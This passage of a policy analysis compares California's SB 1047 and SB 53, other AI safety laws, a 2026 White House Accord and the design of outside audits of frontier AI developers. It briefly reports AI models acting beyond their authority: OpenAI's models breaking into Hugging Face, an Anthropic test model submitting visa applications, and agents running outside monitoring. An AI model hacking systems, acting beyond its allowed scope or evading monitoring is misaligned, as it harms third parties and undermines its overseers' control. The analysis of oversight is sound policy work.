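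SB 1047's fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a company failed to publish its plan, the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply but couldn't have fined it. SB 53 allows a fine in that case, but it is much weaker than SB 1047 when a violation causes actual harm.

SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. SB 1047 covered all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrower coverage. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general labour law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken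 SB 53. But they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law, and whistleblowers had most wanted protection for those reports.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told the news site CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety procedures required. Such a release probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. An employee could still report it if it broke the company's published plan, because the law now requires the company to follow that plan.

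### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the state Assembly that it didn't support SB 1047 as written and proposed an alternative. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state wouldn't judge the plan in advance. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

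Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes, one of which replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a looser duty to take "reasonable care". The next table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the two final texts.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit penalties before any harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines for missing plans, false statements, unreported incidents and broken plans |
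| Let the quality of a safety plan affect liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No rule on liability |
| Scrap a proposed state agency for frontier models | Yes, but an existing agency took over some of its powers | No new agency |
| Drop identity checks on customers who rent huge amounts of computing | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No, though their employers' duties shrank | Yes |

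Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs as the most significant amendment, and attributes it to Anthropic. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain of this.

SB 53 therefore looks a lot like Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the harder incentives at its core, such as stronger liability, though victims can still sue under ordinary California law. Anthropic had warned Newsom that if a law required only openness, companies could adopt very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company asked for more detail about tests and for regulators who could update the rules, but didn't mention liability.

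### Objections to cost

Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator suggesting that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false", according to Transformer. The bill would originally have made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's tests, but the August amendments removed that provision.

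Start-ups had little to fear directly, because few could spend $100 million training a model. Anthropic, then much smaller than Google or Meta, thought companies like itself could manage the costs.

The objection was stronger for open-weight models. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and users could retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 would have moved responsibility to the user only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, and removing safeguards costs far less. Meta would have had to take reasonable care over copies that it couldn't monitor or recall. The rule would have made releasing a model riskier for Meta than for OpenAI, which keeps its main models on its own computers, though one could answer that a company should think about this before it publishes a dangerous model.

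Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-weight models would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models took the lead even though Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Objections of principle

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted one national rule. It argued in a letter to Wiener that federal agencies have the expertise to judge weapons risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that differing state laws would slow American companies. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

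National rules would be better in several ways. They would cover a developer that left California, and the government's weapons experts could help write them. Anthropic agreed that federal rules were preferable in theory, but didn't expect Congress to act in time. In its letter, OpenAI supported three federal bills that would have backed a federal institute for AI safety, given researchers access to computing, and paid for AI education. None would have required OpenAI to publish or follow a safety plan, so in practice it was asking California to give up a binding law without a federal one to replace it.

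Meta complained that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had raised a similar problem, because it had found its own safety policy ambiguous when it first applied it to a product. The lack of settled standards is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into law, but it's a weaker objection to a duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply to new products without an agreed standard.

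Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, however, supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. But SB 53, which he signed, uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties, so it covers fewer developers than SB 1047 would have. He probably treated the bills differently because of what they required of developers. In the veto message, he also rejected the idea that California should leave regulation to the federal government, and wrote that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

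### How OpenAI's position changed

In August 2025, a month before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already signed an agreement with a US agency and had announced that it would sign the EU code. A testing agreement with a federal agency needn't protect whistleblowers or require public reports, so OpenAI could have met California's requirements without doing either.

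The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea. California may accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law.

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and better security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He thinks such rules could create a "moat" around established developers, but also that the protections might be necessary.

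The break-in gave OpenAI a real reason to change its mind. But by then it had already put much of this monitoring and security in place at "great cost", so a new rule would cost its rivals more than OpenAI. The proposal would be better evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind if it included something the company hadn't yet done. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI now supports "compatible" state laws as a possible basis for a national one. Meta also became more supportive, calling SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

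### New York, Europe and the size of the fines

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The amended version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours and in creating an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee those companies. It takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on safety plans and incident reports.

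The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused because it thought the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, so it has to show that it complies in another way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines.

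The next table applies each maximum fine to Anthropic. It assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, four times the third-quarter figure, and a model that cost $1 billion to train.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.0015% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.004% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.15% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 0.44% |
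| EU AI Act | about $2 billion | 3% |

A $1 million fine equals what Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. For a company that only just reaches SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, it would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. Fines can add up over repeated violations, but it would take 2,000 violations to match the European maximum. A $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision of the developer in the earlier example, which would lose $20 million in profit by testing for another month.

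A breach could still cost a company much more than the fine. A lawsuit from the attorney general would alarm customers and force the company to hand over documents, and people harmed by the model could use the findings in their own lawsuits. Listed companies such as Anthropic would also have to explain the matter to investors.

### Compliance since January 2026

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its main American rivals already had safety frameworks they could adapt.

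The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", and its safety framework seemed to require extra safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted the wording was ambiguous. A company can defend itself more easily under SB 53 if its framework is vague.

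California has not publicly fined any company under SB 53. That is little evidence of how well companies have complied, because their incident reports are confidential, as are the summaries they normally send the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. The state's first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until 2027.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires reports when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk leads to harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's models hurt nobody and did far less damage than that. The law also requires reports when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially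 greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply, and that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to leave such incidents out.

SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the attorney general within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this clearly increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, but a company that wanted to keep a similar one quiet might have no duty to report it under SB 53.

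### Old practice, new duties and weaker promises

Wiener's office described SB 53 in a California State Senate press release as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic likewise said it would formalise what many developers already did. This is mostly true of the safety plans, but several duties are new:

- A large developer must publish its safety report no later than the day it releases a model. Google and xAI, which published theirs weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, would now risk a fine if those models were above the computing threshold.
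- The threshold depends on computing, not on how a model compares with its rivals. OpenAI could no longer skip a report by saying that a model such as GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier, unless it had used too little computing to qualify.
- Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.
- Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must tell directors about those concerns every quarter.

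When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without the bill, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law has done more to protect disclosure than safety. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety, and a company may weaken its safety plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could apparently weaken its plan, release a model that the old version would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later.

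Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law probably didn't apply to the pledge, because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in the legal document, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing an explanation, and it did publish one.

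A company can therefore put the promises it is sure of keeping in its legal plan and make more ambitious ones elsewhere. That is better than having no ambitious promises, but the state can enforce only those in the plan. A law with a minimum standard, such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, would still have applied after a company weakened its own policy.

### Campaign money and federal override

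Companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than SB 53 could cost them in fines. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours a single, light national rule, raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta had committed $65 million to state elections by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules. Anthropic's donation alone is 20 times the maximum fine under SB 53, so both sides presumably had future laws in mind.

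Money didn't decide the November 2026 elections. The newsletter Transformer judged afterwards that the industry's groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, but that AI seemed to have swayed votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress for many other reasons.

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them through the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

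Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the latest attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would create federal rules and block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. Its effect on safety would depend on whether the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced. If they were weaker, the three-year limit would reduce the harm, but AI could change a lot in that time.

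California's legislators are moving in the opposite direction. On the first day of their new session in December 2026, they introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports. Unlike SB 53, a speed limit would directly restrict how fast a company could build its next model. The federal draft would block this kind of state rule.

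## The 2026 White House Accord and outside auditors

California's proposed speed limits have no federal counterpart. The main federal safety measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Each of the six companies promised to have an outsider check its safety controls.

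### What the companies signed

The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this one, and no foreign developer signed. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
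2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". The text sets no minimum, so a company that intends its filters to stop 60% of dangerous requests could pass by stopping 60%. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

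The Accord contains no penalties, so a company that openly decided not to hire an auditor would owe nothing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Lying about having hired an auditor could still get a company into legal trouble, because securities law forbids misleading investors, and all the signatories except OpenAI are listed or belong to a listed company.

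*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) was more favourable, calling the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the framework as a start, and according to its text, turning the four layers into law may make sense over time. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

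### The December deadlines

In early October, Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), which cites a State Department spokesman. By mid-October, the task force had told AI companies to report such incidents and had started work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

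The Accord itself gave no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

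As of 6 December, the promises were still voluntary and the auditors had no date by which to finish.

A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so it may sign the contract before it has settled what the auditor will measure. Starting early would let the auditor criticise the draft standards, but the auditor might then be judging rules it had helped to write. The board committees are also unlikely to have an audit report by their first meeting.

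### What an auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a much fuller audit, in which independent experts study non-public information and publish their conclusions. It recommends examining individual models and the company as a whole, including how the company uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions.

Events at OpenAI show why auditors should examine a company's decisions as well as its models. Duball, citing the *New York Times*, reports that staff raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed those warnings to an auditor, but reading internal messages and speaking to staff without their managers might have.

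For example, a company might claim that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. The auditor would first need a complete list of those agents, and would check it against records the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills. It would then examine a random sample. If 1% of the agents on the list ran without monitoring, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 a 95% chance. But if the company had left the unmonitored agents off the list, no sample would include them. The auditor would also need to know what managers did when the monitoring raised an alarm.

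METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since widened the monitoring's coverage. The reviewers had deep access for three weeks and could hardly have found the same gaps by reading OpenAI's public documents. OpenAI chose to give them that access, and the Accord leaves the choice to each company because it doesn't say which models, records or employees an auditor may see.

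### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ so much in depth that the public learns very little from the word "audited." *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

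In the monitoring example, an audit at the lowest level might show that the system worked for three weeks on the agents the auditor knew about. To conclude that no agent had escaped monitoring all year, the auditor would need ongoing access and its own way to check that the company's records were complete.

The Accord doesn't specify a level of scrutiny. One company could pay for a three-week check and another for a year of close inspection, and both would have kept their promise.

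### Publishing a bad result and acting on it

Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Companies have good reason to keep some details private, because a full account of their weak points would help attackers. An auditor could give the board the full report and publish a shorter one that states the conclusion, the assurance level, any serious unsolved problems and what the company refused to show the auditor. The refusals matter most to readers because they help them judge how far to trust the conclusion.

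If the auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The Accord doesn't set a deadline, allow the auditor to stop a release or require anyone to tell the government. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under a separate agreement with California, and an auditor's report would give the committee evidence that didn't come from managers.

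A written warning can also expose directors to lawsuits. Delaware courts let shareholders sue directors who ignore signs of a danger central to the business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting safety and obtained a settlement of $237.5 million, though insurers paid it.

People harmed by a model could also use an audit report as evidence. That would help victims but give companies a reason to prefer auditors who write vaguely. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists clear liability rules among the conditions for its proposal to work.

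### When the audited company pays

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason not to upset the client.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen expert who had objected to its accounting, the firm took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits over several years by a total of almost $600 million.

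Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act left companies paying for their own audits but changed almost everything else about the relationship:

| | Financial audits under the Act | Audits under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The company |
| Other paid work for the same client | Mostly banned | No rule |
| Who sets the auditing standards | A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Nobody yet |
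| Who inspects the auditor | The PCAOB | Nobody |
| What the public sees | The auditor's signed opinion | Whatever the company chooses to publish |

The Act also made it illegal for executives to mislead an auditor and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to a colleague after five years.

These reforms reduced the conflict but did not end bad audits. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

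A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule.

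AI companies could easily afford a similar fund. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about 75 minutes at its third-quarter rate. Finding the auditors would be harder. Few people outside the companies understand these systems well, and many of those who do have worked for one of the companies or might want to. Random assignment would also expose each company's secrets to more people over time.

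METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it still depends on them for access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

The task force could borrow from the accounting reforms without waiting for Congress, for example by asking the companies to let their independent directors choose the auditor. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020.

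### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

An auditor sees only what the company agrees to show, but the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

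The FTC is relying on its existing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, such as a safeguard that a company advertises but doesn't use. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The rule against deception could give the Accord some legal force, because the FTC could sue a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls.

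The same powers are less suited to catastrophic risk. The FTC can't require a developer to get its approval before releasing a model, and it would have to argue that people who never bought the model count as injured consumers. Companies can challenge its demands in court. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so the public may learn nothing from an inquiry for years.

In most cases, the FTC can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order that governs the company's future conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

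That case also shows that outside auditors can miss serious problems. The 2012 order required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively. A year later the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The 2019 order therefore let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers said. The FTC could seek similar terms if its present inquiry ends in a settlement. Under those terms, Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't replace its auditor at will.

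FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force, so he is investigating two companies while helping to negotiate with them about the Accord. That may encourage the companies to keep their promises, but it could also tempt the government to be lenient with a company that cooperates.

### How much the audits could reduce the risk

Gan used the three-company race model to estimate how much the Accord could lower the chance of catastrophe. In that model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, but audits could reduce the risk if they led companies to work harder on safety.

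Gan doesn't try to predict how much harder. The estimate instead assumes that every company raises the share of its computing devoted to safety research, and then calculates how fast they would choose to race:

| Computing spent on safety | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance with the same safety share and a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (starting point) | 50% | 75% | 6% |
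| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Safety research makes each advance less dangerous, which gives companies more reason to move fast. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but companies would speed up and raise it to 66%.

A fall from an assumed 75% to 54% would be a large benefit, but it depends on a fivefold increase in safety research that the Accord doesn't require. In the last row, the companies also have no computing left to serve customers. The model allows this because it counts only each company's value at the end of the race and ignores its revenue before then. A real company would need revenue to pay its bills and would have to spend less on research, so the increase in speed is probably exaggerated.

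The model doesn't represent the audits themselves either. The most direct way the Accord could help is for an auditor to catch a faulty control before it causes a disaster, and the model can't show whether that would happen. It also leaves out the possibility that an unfavorable audit report leads a board to delay an AI model, which would slow that company down.

Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory, but companies could still develop models as fast as they liked. The AI Futures Project's scenario, the source of Gan's 75%, includes a stricter system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. The forecasters judged that this system would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Auditors hired under the Accord could learn to make such estimates, but a cap would also require a government willing to stop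 a company that exceeded it.
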